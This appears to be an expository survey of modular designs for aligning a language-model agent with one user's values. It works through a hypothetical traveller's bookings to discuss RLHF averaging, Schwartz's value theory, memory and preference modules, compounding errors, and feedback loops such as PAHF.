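# Modular designs for keeping a language-model agent aligned with one user's values

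## What it means for an agent to follow one person's values

A language-model agent is a large language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, a mail account or a payment service, as well as answer in text. People now use such agents to compare hotels, reply to invitations and buy tickets. Alignment usually means making an AI system act as people want, and most work on it has aimed at people in general. Aligning an agent with a single user is a narrower task because the agent has to act on that user's priorities, including in situations the user never described. One way to build such an agent is to split the task among modules. Each module is a part of the agent with one job and a defined input and output, and developers can inspect or replace it separately. For instance, one module might collect the user's corrections, and another might store what the agent has learned from them.

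Mara, a hypothetical user, has a language-model agent that books her travel and handles her mail. She ranks her family's comfort first, the climate second and saving money third.

### Instruction, preference and value

Mara writes to her assistant, "Book me a trip to my sister's wedding." This is an instruction, meaning what the user asks for now. It specifies little beyond the destination and date, which the assistant can find in her mail. It leaves out that Mara's father, who is 79 and has a bad hip, will travel with her.

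A preference is a user's ranking of particular options in a particular setting. Mara took the train on each of her last six work trips when she could have flown, so the assistant has reason to think she prefers trains to planes for work travel. A value is a lasting priority that guides a person's choices across many settings. Mara takes the train because she cares about the climate, and the same value may also guide what she eats and how she heats her flat. Beliefs connect values to preferences. According to *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (2019), what people believe about a particular object shapes what their values motivate them to do about it. Mara's care for the climate leads her to prefer trains only because she believes they emit less than planes. If she came to doubt this about a particular line, her preference would change without any change in her value.

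Instruction, preference and value can also conflict. Suppose Mara adds "as cheaply as you can", and the assistant finds an overnight coach with a change at 3 a.m., a nine-hour train that costs more, and a two-hour direct flight that costs most. Her instruction favours the coach, her past choices favour the train, and her highest value, given her father's hip, favours the flight. None of these should automatically take precedence. Mara wrote the instruction without knowing about the 3 a.m. change, and she formed her preference on trips she took alone.

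Mara's ranking of her values is not enough to choose between the flight and the train either, because it doesn't show how much of one value she would trade for another. Suppose the flight scores 0.9 for comfort, 0.1 for climate and 0.3 for cost, and the train scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6. With weights of 0.5 for comfort, 0.3 for climate and 0.2 for cost, the train wins by 0.69 to 0.54. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the flight wins by 0.75 to 0.645. Both sets of weights are consistent with her ranking. Designers therefore often want a value profile, which records how much each value on a fixed list matters to one user, rather than only a ranking.

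### How one model comes to serve everyone

How the assistant handles Mara's request depends on its underlying language model. A language model generates a continuation of the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can process at once. For an agent, the window holds the user's messages, tool results, and the prompt, which is text a developer or user writes to direct the model. Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples to adjust its internal parameters. Information about Mara can therefore reach the model mainly through its context window or its parameters.

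At first, neither contains anything about her. Developers shape a model's default behaviour largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes as part of the dominant paradigm. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 articles, gives the general recipe. Developers start from a model trained to predict text and often fine-tuned on example replies. They generate several replies to the same prompt and pay crowdworkers to compare them. They train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons so that it gives preferred replies a higher score. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its replies score highly.

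In one common form, the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater picks one reply over the other:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the replies, and p is the probability that a rater picks A. The function r takes the prompt and the reply as inputs, but not the user. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful caveats. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of directness, so training pushes the model towards directness for everyone, including the 40%. Gârbacea's further claim that such a reward model cannot distinguish unanimous raters from evenly split ones seems too strong, since an even split produces a gap near zero. However, the score cannot distinguish a divided population from one in which every rater wavers, and only a divided population would gain from different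 treatment for different people.

This training produces a single policy, which in reinforcement learning means the rule a system uses to choose what to do. Mara gets the same policy as everyone else until something about her enters the context window. The people whose judgments formed that policy are a small and particular group. Almost all of the 50 articles on large language models that Kirk and colleagues reviewed used crowdworkers, and in at least 13 the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing seed examples or evaluating outputs. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often choose which values the annotators should favour, while most end users have little influence.

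### Schwartz's theory of basic values

To record Mara's values, a designer needs a list of values to choose from. The most common list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In 1992 he described basic values as "trans-situational" goals, meaning that a person carries them from one situation to the next. The more a value matters to the person, the more it guides their choices. He proposed ten. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same range of values into nineteen. The rows below list the values in their order around a circle, so the last is next to the first.

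| Ten-value version | What the person seeks | Nineteen-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought; self-direction–action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Power–dominance; power–resources; face |
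| Security | Safety and stability | Security–personal; security–societal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conformity–rules; conformity–interpersonal |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Benevolence–caring; benevolence–dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Universalism–concern; universalism–nature; universalism–tolerance |

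Schwartz derived the circle of values from the conflicts people face when they try to express two values in one act. Defying an authority, for example, expresses both self-direction and stimulation but clashes with conformity. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite concern for others. Schwartz and his co-authors compare the circle to a colour wheel, where the boundaries between neighbouring colours are drawn partly for convenience.

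The questionnaire for the nineteen values has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. Each portrait describes a person's goals or wishes, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves, for instance on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Averaging the three answers for each value gives a value profile of nineteen numbers. Schwartz and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries. Their analyses distinguished all nineteen values and largely supported the predicted order. Nearly two thirds of the respondents were students, and all were recruited by convenience sampling, so the results are evidence about how values are structured, not about how common each one is.

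Mara's first priority corresponds to benevolence–caring and her second to universalism–nature. Saving money has no obvious place on the list. Power–resources is the closest in wording, but a person can be thrifty without wanting power, so a profile based only on the questionnaire would probably miss this priority. Her first two values are also close together on the circle, where the theory predicts compatibility, but they conflict over the flight to the wedding. The circle describes tendencies over many acts and many people, so an assistant can't use it to determine which values will conflict in a particular booking.

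### Whether values hold across situations

The most attractive part of the definition to an agent's designer is "trans-situational". If Mara's values hold across situations, the assistant can use what it learns from her mail when it books her travel.

Some evidence links people's values to their everyday behavior. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) related the values of 703 people to how often they performed 209 everyday acts, none of which the researchers had chosen for its relevance to values. In a second study, they asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them during that time. Both studies found meaningful associations between values and behavior. They also distinguish a value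 trait, which is what matters to a person in general, from a value state, which is what matters to them in a particular situation. Someone who prizes benevolence is more sensitive to occasions that call for it, but does not act benevolently on every occasion.

However, the associations are often weak. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) reviewed earlier studies of specific moral behaviours and found that significant correlations did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3, so general moral values explained at best 4 to 9% of the variation. In their own three studies, general values again predicted behaviour poorly, and values worded for the specific context did somewhat better. They measured moral values from two theories other than Schwartz's, but their explanation also applies to his list: the priority people give a value depends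 on the situation. In their example, a civil servant puts fairness above loyalty and refuses to rush through a friend's permit, but would not toss a coin to decide whether to save that friend or a stranger from drowning.

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* attributes to Seligman and Katz the more radical view that people rebuild their order of values for each issue they face. *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak* (2021) offers some support for this view, as its French respondents gave their values different importance in the first lockdown than in ordinary life.

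Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over people who care about a value and people who do not. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) estimated the correlation between values and behavior at different levels of importance and found it stronger among people who rated the value highly. Highly important values also change less over time, according to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024). Both results compare people with one another, so they make it reasonable to guess, but do not strictly show, that Mara's first value guides her better than her third. A value profile looks most useful as a starting guess that is reliable for the highest-ranked values and that the assistant has to check against the facts of the situation.

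### The argument for aligning with an individual

The argument for individual alignment starts from the premise that people's values and preferences legitimately differ. Some readers want formal notation and others want an analogy, and neither group is mistaken about quality. Gârbacea argues that no average is neutral when people differ over risk, privacy or politics, because choosing a midpoint is itself a value judgment. Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over directly to RLHF.

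The 60/40 example is enough to show that averaging loses these differences, without Arrow's theorem. The loss grows with the number of matters considered. If 60% of users share the majority taste on each of three independent matters, only about 22% share it on all three.

The loss plausibly matters once an agent acts for the user, because a user can ignore unsuitable advice in conversation, but an agent may make an unsuitable purchase. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) treats the relation between user and agent as a principal–agent problem, in which someone delegates a decision to another who has imperfect information and possibly different aims. The agent never observes Mara's true preferences, only proxies such as her prompts, past behaviour and demographic details. The paper also collects early evidence that agents choose more uniformly than people do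 and concentrate demand on a few products. It is conceptual and leaves the testing to others, so the premise that the loss matters rests more on plausible reasoning than on measured harm.

One objection is that a coarser approach would be enough. Models with one policy already serve hundreds of millions of people, and a handful of group-level policies might serve the rest. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have no personalised system to compare with, and reports gains of 15 to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. Those gains are weak evidence about delegated purchases. Gârbacea also describes preferences as a set of clusters, which gives the group-level view some support. Group membership is probably a good first guess about a new user, but it isn't enough on its own, because two people who both put family first can still disagree about whether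 the climate outweighs the fare. Reusens and colleagues leave open whether shared agents can serve such users well.

Shared standards are also valuable. If every user's agent behaves differently, auditors and regulators have a harder job, and people who never chose the agent may be harmed. Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation in response, in which style and emphasis vary between users but accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. This addresses the objection only as far as someone can define which behaviour may vary.

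The last objection is that if stated values predict choices poorly, as the weak correlations above suggest, the assistant might do better to ignore them and copy what Mara does. The findings of Lee and colleagues weaken this objection but don't remove it. Past behaviour is also imperfect evidence. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* (2025) notes that shortages of money or time can keep people from acting on values they hold, and an assistant that copied Mara's choices would reproduce the effects of those constraints. Predicting her choices may also be the wrong aim. If Mara cares about the climate but flies out of habit, she may not want the assistant to keep booking flights for her.

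### Three tests of success

Whether such an assistant has succeeded depends on the test. An evaluator can ask whether its choices match Mara's value profile, whether she is satisfied, or whether the choices serve her considered interests, meaning what she would endorse with the relevant facts and time to reflect. Suppose the assistant books the flight because her profile puts the most weight on family comfort. The booking matches her profile, but the price annoys Mara, who asked for something cheap. A month later, after comparing trips with a cousin who took the coach, she says she would choose the flight again.

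Matching is the easiest to measure because a program can compare choices with recorded weights without asking the user, but a match is informative only if the profile is accurate. A model with a profile in its prompt can also describe the user's values well and still act on different ones. Measuring satisfaction requires asking Mara, and her answer depends on which alternatives she has seen. She may also be more satisfied with an assistant simply because it flatters her.

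Considered interests cannot be measured directly. An evaluator can ask Mara again later, or show her the options the assistant rejected and see whether she would reverse the decision. Gârbacea warns that a system that satisfies people's current preferences too smoothly may also remove the occasions when they would have revised those preferences. If the assistant books the train every time because Mara used to choose it, she may keep approving the tickets without considering whether she still wants to travel that way.

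## Dividing the agent into modules

Suppose the assistant books Mara's father, who has a bad hip, onto the overnight coach. It may have failed to record the bad hip, failed to find that record when she asked for the trip, or given it too little weight against the fare. If one model handles the recording, retrieval and weighing in a single step, a developer sees only the wrong booking. In a modular design, the developer can check what passed from one step to the next and find where the mistake began.

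### What counts as a module

A memory module is an example of a module as defined earlier. It takes the current request as input and returns a short list of relevant notes from the agent's records about the user. A developer can test it alone by sending it requests and checking which notes come back, and can replace it with any part that takes the same input and returns the same kind of output. The definition doesn't limit what is inside a module, so it may contain a database query, a formula or a second language model.

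Two simpler designs lack these boundaries. Developers could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on Mara's past messages and choices. Whatever the copy learned about her would be stored in its parameters, where nobody could look up whether it included her father's hip. Developers would have to retrain the copy to correct a mistake, and start over whenever they changed the underlying model. Alternatively, they could put everything they have on Mara into one long prompt. She could read and edit that prompt, but the model would select the relevant facts, weigh them and choose an action in one step, so developers could not test these tasks separately.

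*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists four places where a design can keep a user's preferences: text in the prompt, encoded vectors, trained parameters, and workflows or databases outside the model. A modular agent can use any or all of them, as long as each part has a defined input and output. One part could be a small model that developers fine-tune for one user.

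Some evidence suggests that a separate memory works better than a long prompt. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on earlier sessions, agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while those with only a long context completed roughly 45%. Because the tasks mainly test recall, we can't infer from this result whether a separate module for weighing values would also help.

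A text file of notes about Mara is a harder case. She can inspect it and a developer can replace it, but a file does nothing by itself. If the agent pastes the whole file into every prompt, the design is just a long prompt stored on disk. The file becomes part of a module once there are fixed operations for reading and writing it. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built such a memory from short plain-language notes. The rest of their agent can add a note, update one, check for near-duplicates or request the few notes most relevant to a task. It worked with either of the two storage systems they put behind these operations.

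The rule for reading the file also affects results. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) added a memory agent to an acting agent on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. The memory agent kept a bank of notes and, before each step, either sent the acting agent a short reminder or sent nothing. This scored higher on average than showing the acting agent the entire bank at every step. A module is therefore best thought of as the notes together with the rules for reading and writing them.

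### One request through a complete design

A complete design for Mara's assistant might have six modules. When she writes, "Book me a trip to my sister's wedding," the memory module receives the request and returns three notes: she ranks family comfort first, she took the train on her last six work trips, and her father has a bad hip. If the module searched only for notes about travel, it could miss the one about the hip, because the agent filed it under health.

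The transfer module receives these notes and a description of the new task, and returns the notes that apply to that task. Mara took those trains alone and for work, so the module should pass on her concern for the climate but mark her preference for trains as uncertain. It fails if it treats a habit from work trips as a rule for family travel, or if it discards her concern for the climate along with her preference for trains.

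Next, the preference model receives the remaining notes and the options from a travel search, and returns a score for each option. With the first set of weights from the earlier example, it scores the train 0.15 higher than the flight. It is most likely to fail by getting Mara's ranking right but her weights wrong.

The feedback module receives the scores and returns either a question for Mara or nothing. Here the question might be whether she would pay more to spare her father a nine-hour journey. If she says yes, the preference model gives comfort more weight, and the flight then scores highest. If the module treats a gap of 0.15 as decisive, it returns nothing and the error in the weights goes uncorrected.

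The behaviour module turns the chosen option into an action, here a draft booking and a message to Mara. It can draft a booking for the right flight but leave out the airport assistance her father needs. The supervision module then shows Mara the draft and passes back her approval, her changes or an order to stop. If it shows only the flight and its price, she may approve without learning that a train was available. Her corrections go to the feedback module and then into memory, where they will affect later trips.

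### The Choice Vectors pipeline

*Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that covers much of this sequence. It connects a short quiz, a numerical record of the user's values, a method of steering the model and a knowledge graph.

The quiz presents about ten pairs of statements, such as "Keep communication casual and friendly" and "Maintain professional distance", and the user picks one from each pair. Each pick moves a score along a known dimension, which in this example runs from formal to casual. The team had previously tried a long survey, which few people completed, and a chat, which about 20% of users left after a few exchanges. They report that with the quiz, users took less than ten seconds per choice and the drop-out rate fell by more than half.

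The system makes a value vector from a few texts the user likes and a few the user dislikes. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The system averages the activations for the liked texts and subtracts the average for the disliked ones. It can also ask the model to write two extremes, such as a warm reply and a cold one, and subtract the activations of one from those of the other. Adding the vector to the model's activations while it writes for this user shifts its output towards the preferred style.

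The knowledge graph stores preferences as items joined by labelled links. One item might record that the user prefers honesty to politeness. A link could limit this preference to direct messages, and an attached vector could make the model more direct. In the proposed design, a written rule in the graph overrides a vector that conflicts with it.

The pilot study had 20 participants, aged from their twenties to their fifties and mostly from Western backgrounds. The team recruited them through university mailing lists and personal contacts. Most finished the quiz within three minutes. For several participants, the researchers also computed a vector from two or three texts the person found appealing and two or three they found unappealing. Participants then judged text that a small model, either GPT-2 or LLaMA-7B, had written with and without the vector. Between 70% and 85% found that the vector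 brought the style or tone closer to their declared preference.

If all 20 took part, that range corresponds to 14 to 17 people. Watson and colleagues don't explain whose vectors the other participants judged, and they mention no blinding. They also report no comparison with a prompt that stated the preference in words, although they conclude from their own review of encoding methods that plain text descriptions remain the most reliable way to convey preferences to a language model. The participants judged the style of a text, and nobody tested whether a vector makes an agent choose a better train.

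The rest of the pipeline had less testing or none. A handful of advanced users tried the graph and liked seeing how the system weighed their preferences, but found it too slow for casual use. The team drew no quantitative conclusions from this, and suggested automating the conversion of quiz answers into graph links in later work. They also sketched an oversight part that checks an agent's plans before it acts, using three hypothetical cases that they called "paper prototypes" and did not run. In one, a hospital system recommends a blood transfusion for a patient whose religion forbids it, and the oversight part sends the plan back. The pilot therefore gives modest support to the quiz and the vectors, and very little to the claim that the four parts work better together.

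### Preference agents and later advisers

An earlier design used fewer parts and tested them more thoroughly. In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, which they called a preference agent, to write rules about a user's style. They then gave those rules to a large model that did the writing.

To make the training data, the large model first wrote an email with no information about the user. It then compared its draft with the email the user had sent and wrote rules describing the difference, such as how formal or brief the user tends to be. The researchers fine-tuned the small model, Llama-3-8B, to produce these rules from a description of the task. For each new email, the small model wrote rules and the large model followed them. The small model could train on a consumer computer with 16 GB of graphics memory, and the large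 model's parameters never changed.

Tests of the method used emails from 15 Enron employees, reviews by 15 Amazon customers and articles from *The New Yorker*. GPT-4o and human judges chose which output more closely resembled the real text. The figures below combine the three datasets and three large models.

| Alternative | Wins for preference agents, GPT-4o judging | Wins for preference agents, humans judging |
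|---|---|---|
| Large model with no information about the user | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Large model with a few examples in its prompt | 62.0% | 73.4% |
| Small model fine-tuned directly on the user's texts | 83.9% | 92.2% |
| Preference agent trained without the comparison drafts | 63.4% | 52.0% |

The wide margin over direct fine-tuning is hard to interpret, because the fine-tuned model was small and wrote the text itself, while the rules guided a much larger model. The prompt with examples is a fairer comparison, and the preference agents still did better. The last row suggests that the comparison drafts made little difference to human readers. The *New Yorker* articles came from 401 authors, so they mostly test a house style rather than an individual's. A separate check gives better evidence of personalisation. The team trained five agents, each on a different Enron employee's emails, and tested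 each agent on all five employees' emails. Agents generally did best on the person whose emails they had learned from.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later developed the idea of a small model guiding a large one, but dropped the written training rules. The small model advises the large model, which acts on the advice, and reinforcement learning rewards the adviser when the result is good. When GPT-4o mini wrote the reviews, the trained adviser got them to match simulated users' preferred reading level 99.6% of the time. This was better than a prompt listing every user's exact preferences, perhaps because with that prompt the large model had to find and apply the right entry unaided. However, the preferences were simple and training needed many scored attempts. Each of five simulated users supplied about 90 review prompts, and the adviser went through them several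 times with a score for every attempt. Training an adviser this way for Mara would require her to score hundreds of draft bookings, which she won't do.

### The argument for modularity

The case for dividing an agent into modules is that people can inspect the parts, replace them, correct them and move them to a new model. The designs above support these claims to different degrees.

Inspection works well when the parts exchange text. Mara can read a note that she prefers trains and object that this holds only for work. She couldn't do that with a value vector, which is a list of numbers. But a rule that looks right to her may still produce something she dislikes. Shashidhar and colleagues found that performance fell by 16.8% when expert annotators, rather than a model, wrote the rules, and they suggest that models and people interpret words such as "concise" differently. Mara would therefore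 have to check the agent's behaviour as well as its notes.

A module is easy to replace, since any new one with the right input and output will run, but the new one may make the whole agent worse. On a set of tax problems, Asawa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. The large model was the same in all three cases, so testing it alone would not have revealed the loss or the gain.

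The claim about correction is well supported when the agent looks up a preference each time it acts. Mara can change one note, and the next booking will reflect the change without any retraining. Changing a small module also protects the large model's abilities. For example, training advisers on review length or on the style of worked solutions left GPT-4o mini's accuracy on mathematics problems essentially unchanged. But a correction changes only the module that receives it, so if the preference model has already computed weights from an old note, someone has to make sure it recomputes them.

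Some parts can be moved to a new model. Advisers trained with GPT-4o mini also personalised the output of GPT-5, scoring 85 to 100% against 40 to 60% for fixed prompts, although on two of the three tasks they did somewhat worse than with their original model. Written rules transfer less well than their plain language suggests, since GPT-4's rules guided Llama models less well than rules written by Llama models. Activation vectors cannot be moved between unlike models. GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, for example, have activations of different lengths, so a developer would have to recompute the vectors from the user's examples. The original record of what Mara chose and said is probably the most portable thing to keep.

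These four claims do not quite establish that Mara should want a modular agent, because dividing the work may reduce performance. Asawa and colleagues compared direct training with the use of an adviser on a translation task where they could train the larger model. Direct training raised the score from 31.17 to 42.38, while an adviser raised it to 38.98, or about 70% of the gain. Developers who can change the model's parameters may therefore get better performance by training it directly, but those who reach the model only through a paid service do not have that option.

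Oversight involves a similar trade-off. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the Choice Vectors article, compares training oversight into a model with running it as a separate module. A built-in version can reason about the task and the user's rules together, but it needs data and computing power for training. An external version works with existing models, but it needs extra coordination and may miss a plan the model has obscured. The researchers built an external version, which checks each plan against rule sets the user has chosen, such as a vegan or a halachic one. In tests on harmful requests, it cut harm scores by up to 98.3%. These tests show that a separate module can stop dangerous actions, but they do not measure how faithfully it follows one person's rules.

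### Errors that compound

A longer chain of modules also has more places to go wrong. Suppose that five modules must all work correctly for a booking to suit Mara, that each is right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The probability that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

so nearly one booking in four contains a mistake somewhere, although every module looks reliable alone.

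Whether the 77% figure holds depends on how developers measured each module's 95% accuracy. If they tested each module on correct output from the earlier modules, the probability that all five are right is the product of the five accuracies, which is 77% even without assuming independence. If they measured each module inside the running agent, the result depends on how the errors overlap. If all five modules fail on the same requests, the whole chain is right 95% of the time. If no two ever fail on the same request, their failures add up to 25% and the chain is right 75% of the time, so the 77% that independence gives is close to the worst case.

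Errors in real agents often overlap, partly because several modules may use the same language model. If that model misreads Mara's message when it writes a note, it may misread it again when it checks the booking. The overlap leaves more bookings free of any error, but the check tends to fail when the note is wrong.

A mistake in one module can also stop an agent from using another. Liang and colleagues tested agents that can ask a question before acting and learn from a correction afterwards, and changed the simulated users' preferences partway through. One version could ask questions but received no corrections. Once its memory contained a confident note, it stopped asking, even though the note was out of date. It then succeeded on 35.7% of tasks that involved fetching and placing household or office objects, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory. But a stale memory was not always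 worse than none. In online shopping, the same version succeeded 56.0% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the agent without memory.

Modules can also make up for one another's failures. *RecMem* (2026) describes a memory with three layers: raw records of conversations, summaries of episodes, and separate facts. With all three, it scored 81.10 on questions about long conversations. Removing the summaries lowered the score only to 79.94, because the facts covered much of the same information. Removing the facts lowered it to 70.58, and removing the raw records lowered it to 51.88. Multiplying the reliabilities of the layers would not account for this overlap, since the memory can still answer correctly when one layer fails.

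A module can help with one task and hurt another. *Choosing How to Remember* (2026) tested a memory that combines linear, graph and hierarchical structures. Without the linear structure, the agent's score for applying preferences to new scenarios fell from 82.46 to 75.44, but its score for suggesting new ideas rose from 36.56 to 40.86. Using the same module repeatedly can also exaggerate a preference. In *Choice Vectors*, Watson and colleagues warn that a mild preference for directness could become bluntness after several rewrites, because each rewrite adds the vector again. They propose capping the vector's strength and gradually reducing it.

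If Mara also reviewed the drafts and fixed half of the bad ones, the share of good bookings would rise from 77% to about 89%. But she is more likely to notice a wrong date than an outdated assumption about what she likes, and she would tend to approve a bad booking that looks plausible.

### What the studies test together

To measure how much these interactions matter, researchers would need to build an agent with feedback, preference learning, structured knowledge, transfer and supervision, then remove each part in turn. None of the designs in the table below has been tested this way, though some studies have tested smaller combinations. *QUMem* (2026) removed each of three memory components, and every removal lowered results on PersonaMem, a benchmark of personalised replies, with larger losses for users with longer histories. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that guidance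 from other users' tasks and access to the current user's preferences complement each other, which is evidence about combining transfer with memory.

Reviews of the field leave the same gap. The framework of Guan and colleagues consists of memory, personalised generation and feedback, with no component for supervision. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 200 publications on agents and values but explicitly excludes the values of individuals. Developers therefore have to infer how a complete agent would perform from tests of its parts, and the memory results above show how unreliable that inference can be.

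| Design | Feedback | Preference learning | Structured knowledge | Transfer to new kinds of task | Supervision | What the experiments isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference agents, Shashidhar and colleagues | None; uses existing texts | Small model that writes rules | None | None | None | Rules against prompts with examples and direct fine-tuning |
| Choice Vectors, Watson and colleagues | Binary questions and liked or disliked texts | Value vectors | Graph, which a handful of users tried | None | Proposed only | Text with and without a vector |
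| Agentic Superego, Watson and colleagues | User selects rules and their strictness | None | Library of rule sets | None | Checks plans before action and can ask the user | Harmful output with and without the check |
| Personalized Agents from Human Feedback, Liang and colleagues | Questions before acting and corrections after | Text notes from feedback | None; a flat list of notes | None; new cases of familiar tasks | None beyond corrections | Memory and each type of feedback |
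| Advisor Models, Asawa and colleagues | Scores from simulated users | Small model that writes advice | None | None; moves to new models | None | Trained adviser against an untrained one and fixed prompts |

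## Feedback before and after an action

The modules that learn and store Mara's preferences get new information only when she responds to something the agent asks or does. These responses, called feedback, are evidence of what she wants. Pre-action feedback is her answer to a question the agent asks before acting, and post-action feedback is her correction after she sees what the agent did.

### Feedback, instructions and permission

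An instruction sets the agent's task, and permission sets which actions it may take. Feedback changes the agent's estimate of what the user wants. One message can do all three. Suppose the assistant proposes the flight to the wedding and Mara replies, "Yes, book it, Dad can't sit for nine hours." She has told it to book the flight, permitted one payment, and given evidence that her father's comfort matters more to her than the fare. The permission covers only that payment, but the assistant should still use the evidence the next time she travels with him.

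An agent can also learn what a user likes without gaining permission to act on it. After Mara has approved ten bookings, the assistant can be more confident about her preferences, but she hasn't agreed that it may pay for the eleventh without asking. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what a user likes from what she has permitted. Its program, FABLE, sits outside an ordinary agent and learns how that agent should act for one user, for example whether it should consult memory, ask a question or answer briefly. Before FABLE chooses, a filter removes every action that permissions, missing tools or required confirmations rule out. Feedback affects only the choice among the remaining actions, so it can't make a forbidden action available.

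### What each kind of feedback reveals

| Kind of feedback | What it reveals | What it costs the user | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good the whole result was | A click | It doesn't show which part was at fault |
| Edit | The version the user wanted, where she changed something | Doing part of the work herself | She may leave faults that aren't worth fixing |
| Correction in words | What was wrong, and sometimes what would be right | A sentence, plus the consequences of the mistake | It may apply only to this occasion |
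| Answer to a question | Her preference on the point the agent raised | An interruption | She may answer without knowing the relevant facts |
| Silence | Very little | Nothing | She may be satisfied, busy or unaware of the mistake |

A rating is easy to give but hard to interpret. If Mara gives the wedding booking two stars, she may dislike the flight, the question the assistant asked first or the long message it sent afterwards. Her score also doesn't show how another approach would have gone. FABLE addresses this by describing each approach through its components: how the agent uses memory, how it gets missing information and how it responds. A low score counts slightly against every component used. If Mara keeps giving low scores to interactions that have only a clarifying question in common, FABLE can infer that she dislikes such questions. Jin and colleagues found that, on the τ²-Bench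 customer-service tasks mentioned earlier, FABLE matched simulated preferences about reply length better than the unmodified agent did but showed no clear gain in completed tasks.

Feedback in words can carry more information, but it often doesn't. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts the negative feedback in real chat logs into four types. Users rephrase the request, point out an error without correcting it, point it out and correct it, or ask for something the reply left out. "That's the wrong ticket" points out an error without correcting it, so Mara's assistant must choose again among the coach, the train and the other flights.

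Even detailed complaints may help less than expected. Liu and his co-authors had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once with only the original request. A reward model that could see the complaint preferred the first rewrite only 48% of the time. The original users might have judged differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that an agent will use a complaint well just because it has one.

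Silence is weaker evidence of approval when the user rarely complains. Suppose Mara dislikes 30% of her bookings and complains about half of those. When she says nothing, the probability that she disliked the booking falls from 30% to about 18%. If she complains about just one in ten of the bookings she dislikes, it falls to about 28%, so her silence is almost no evidence that the assistant chose well.

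### The PAHF loop

A user can answer an agent's questions before it makes a mistake and correct it afterward. Liang and colleagues at Meta and Princeton combined both kinds of feedback in a framework called Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), published in February 2026. PAHF uses the memory of short plain-language notes described in the previous section. For Mara's trip, the feedback loop would work as follows.

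1. The agent searches its memory for the notes closest in meaning to the request and the available options. A language model condenses them into whatever bears on the task. Here, that might be the father's bad hip and Mara's habit of taking trains for work.
2. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question. It might ask whether Mara would pay more to spare her father a nine-hour journey. It stores what it learns from her answer before it acts.
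3. The agent acts on the request, the options, the notes and the answer. Say it books a flight that leaves at 6 a.m.
4. If the choice was wrong, the user corrects it. Mara writes, "Nothing before nine when Dad's coming."
5. A language model judges whether her message contains personal information. The agent ignores a message such as "Thank you". Otherwise, the model summarises the message as a note, and the agent looks for the most similar note it already has. If the similarity exceeds a set threshold, the model merges the two into a revised note that replaces the old one. If not, the agent adds the new note separately.

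The agent also applies this last procedure to answers from the second step. Merging keeps the memory short and lets one correction overwrite an outdated belief, but similarity measures whether two notes concern the same thing, not whether they can both be true. For example, "Mara takes trains for work" and "Mara flies with her father" may be similar enough to merge, and the model then has to keep both conditions in one sentence. If it writes "Mara now prefers flying", the agent will start booking flights for her work trips.

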